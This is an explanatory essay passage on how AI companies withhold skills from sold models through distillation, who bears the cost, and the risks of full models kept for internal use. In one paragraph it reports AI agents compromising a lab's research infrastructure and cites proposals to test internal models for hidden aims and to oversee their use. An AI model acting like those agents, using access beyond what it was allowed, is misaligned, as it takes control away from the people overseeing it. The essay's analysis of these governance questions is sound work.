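A company that already has a full model can have it write whatever training text a stripped model needs, as described earlier. The student can also benefit from data that only the teacher was trained on. In his earlier essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt points out that training on one subject often improves a model at others, and that a student can inherit the improvement by copying the teacher's work on those other subjects. Suppose a teacher that has practised writing exploits becomes better at tracing how a program uses memory. Its ordinary bug fixes will reflect that skill, and a student trained on them can learn it without seeing an exploit. A model trained from the start without exploits would have to learn it some other way. The drawback is that the student has also learned part of what an attacker needs.

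Distillation saves the most compute when it copies what a teacher learned through reinforcement learning. Suppose a model at first solves a hard task once in 100 attempts. Reinforcement learning then needs about 100 attempts to get one success, and a single reward at the end gives little guidance about which steps were right. A trained teacher that succeeds half the time needs about two attempts, and the student learns from every token of the successful one. Greenblatt says that distilling these results back into the original base model takes extremely little compute compared with the reinforcement learning itself, and expects this to remain mostly true.

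He is much less sure about pretraining, and doesn't know whether a developer could distill from the base model GPT-4.5 and match it with a fifth of its training compute. He expects distillation to save more compute when the developer wants only some of what the model learned in pretraining.

The compute needed to withhold a skill therefore depends on where the model learned it. Suppose a company used 100 units of compute on pretraining and another 100 on reinforcement learning, some of it on hacking tasks. It could leave out the hacking practice by going back to the base model and copying the rest of the reinforcement learning, which might take a few units, but the student would keep everything the base model had learned about hacking from text. To leave out virology, which the base model also learned from text, the company would have to train a student from scratch. That would take about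 20 units if the one-fifth figure is right, and up to 100 if distillation saved nothing.

Greenblatt adds that copying may become less efficient if future models do much of their reasoning in internal numbers instead of text, because the student would have to infer more of the teacher's reasoning from its outputs.

### Who bears the loss

When a company keeps a full model for its own work and sells one with a skill removed, its own research does not slow down. Customers who need the missing skill bear most of the loss, though the company pays for the extra training and gives up some sales. Anthropic came close to this arrangement when it sold Opus models trained without hacking practice and kept its Mythos models for itself and selected organisations. A company in this position has little reason of its own to keep the removal narrow, because if it removed too much biology, for example, vaccine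 researchers using the sold model would notice long before its own staff.

If a company's best model has had capabilities removed, the company has to use that model for its own research, which may slow the research down. The delay can compound, because each model helps to build the next. It is probably small if the missing skill is virology or exploit writing, but could be ruinous if it is knowledge of AI. The company also has no stronger model to distill from, so it has to filter its pretraining data, leave tasks out of later training or unlearn the skill afterwards. In return, it doesn't hold a more dangerous model that someone could steal.

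A company that distils a rival's public model may unintentionally produce a student that lacks the skills the rival blocked. Its researchers and customers must then do without those skills until the company trains them back in. The rival loses some of its lead, and the public faces a model with few of the original safeguards. Anthropic gives a similar reason for Fable 5's classifier against frontier AI development. It worries about helping other developers build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards, and it prefers a classifier to relying on its terms of service, which the least scrupulous developers would ignore. The classifier makes distillation less useful to a company that distils the model, and also denies it Fable 5's help with frontier AI research.

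### The model that stays inside

Selling a model with some skills removed does not make the full model safer. Employees could misuse the full model, and a thief who copied its weights would get every skill the company had withheld from the public. Davidson (2025), in *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, argues that a model able to triple the pace of a company's software progress would be among the most dangerous to lose. By Greenblatt's formula, tripling that pace would require research labour to be about seven times as fast. Davidson wants such a company to have security that can keep out a well-funded government, and to get an outside body's approval before it rapidly improves its models.

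An internal model may cause harm even if no one steals it. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down the service in which they ran. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) notes that a model inside a company may have fewer safeguards and wider permissions than the version on sale, and that outsiders know very little about how companies use it. The paper proposes that companies test for hidden aims before internal use and set up a board to oversee that use. In February 2026, METR began a pilot assessment of the risks from agents inside AI companies, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part.

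Withholding a skill also takes help away from defenders, who then have to ask for access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reports that by the time Fable 5 came out, organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and the company had just widened access to more than 200 companies and governments. OpenAI similarly vets security researchers for a less restricted version of GPT-5.5. These programmes return the skill to defenders the companies have approved. A small hospital or an unpaid open-source maintainer is less likely to be approved, though attackers may target both.

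A competitor that sells the same skill can weaken the protection, as already seen with GPT-5.5, and may also take customers. Davidson suggests that companies commit to a limit on how fast they improve their models, but would let a company exceed it to avoid falling behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. A developer that keeps a full model for internal use faces less competitive pressure because its own research doesn't slow down.

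That advantage is also a reason to object. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued in June that a company with the best model should agree not to use it for frontier AI research and should let everyone else use it. He argued, in a passage that Willison reproduces, that this would slow frontier progress and avoid a "dangerous power imbalance". Anthropic instead lets its own researchers use help that it withholds from competitors. Howard's plan would stop the leader from extending its lead, but it would also give everyone access to the model's hacking and biology skills, unless the company withheld those separately. It would help rivals catch up too, and whichever one took the lead would then have to stop using its own model for frontier research.

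Stix and colleagues expect internal use of AI to favor companies that are already ahead, because a company that automates its research can use the gains to automate more of it. Davidson worries that a company with tight control of an AI workforce that produces more intellectual output than millions of top experts could gain political as well as commercial power faster than regulators could respond. This could happen even if the AI did exactly what its owners wanted.

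Governments can also decide who gets the full model. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The order would have denied access to attackers outside the United States, but also to foreign hospitals trying to protect their networks. The Council also mentions reports that Anthropic had placed engineers with the National Security Agency for offensive hacking operations.
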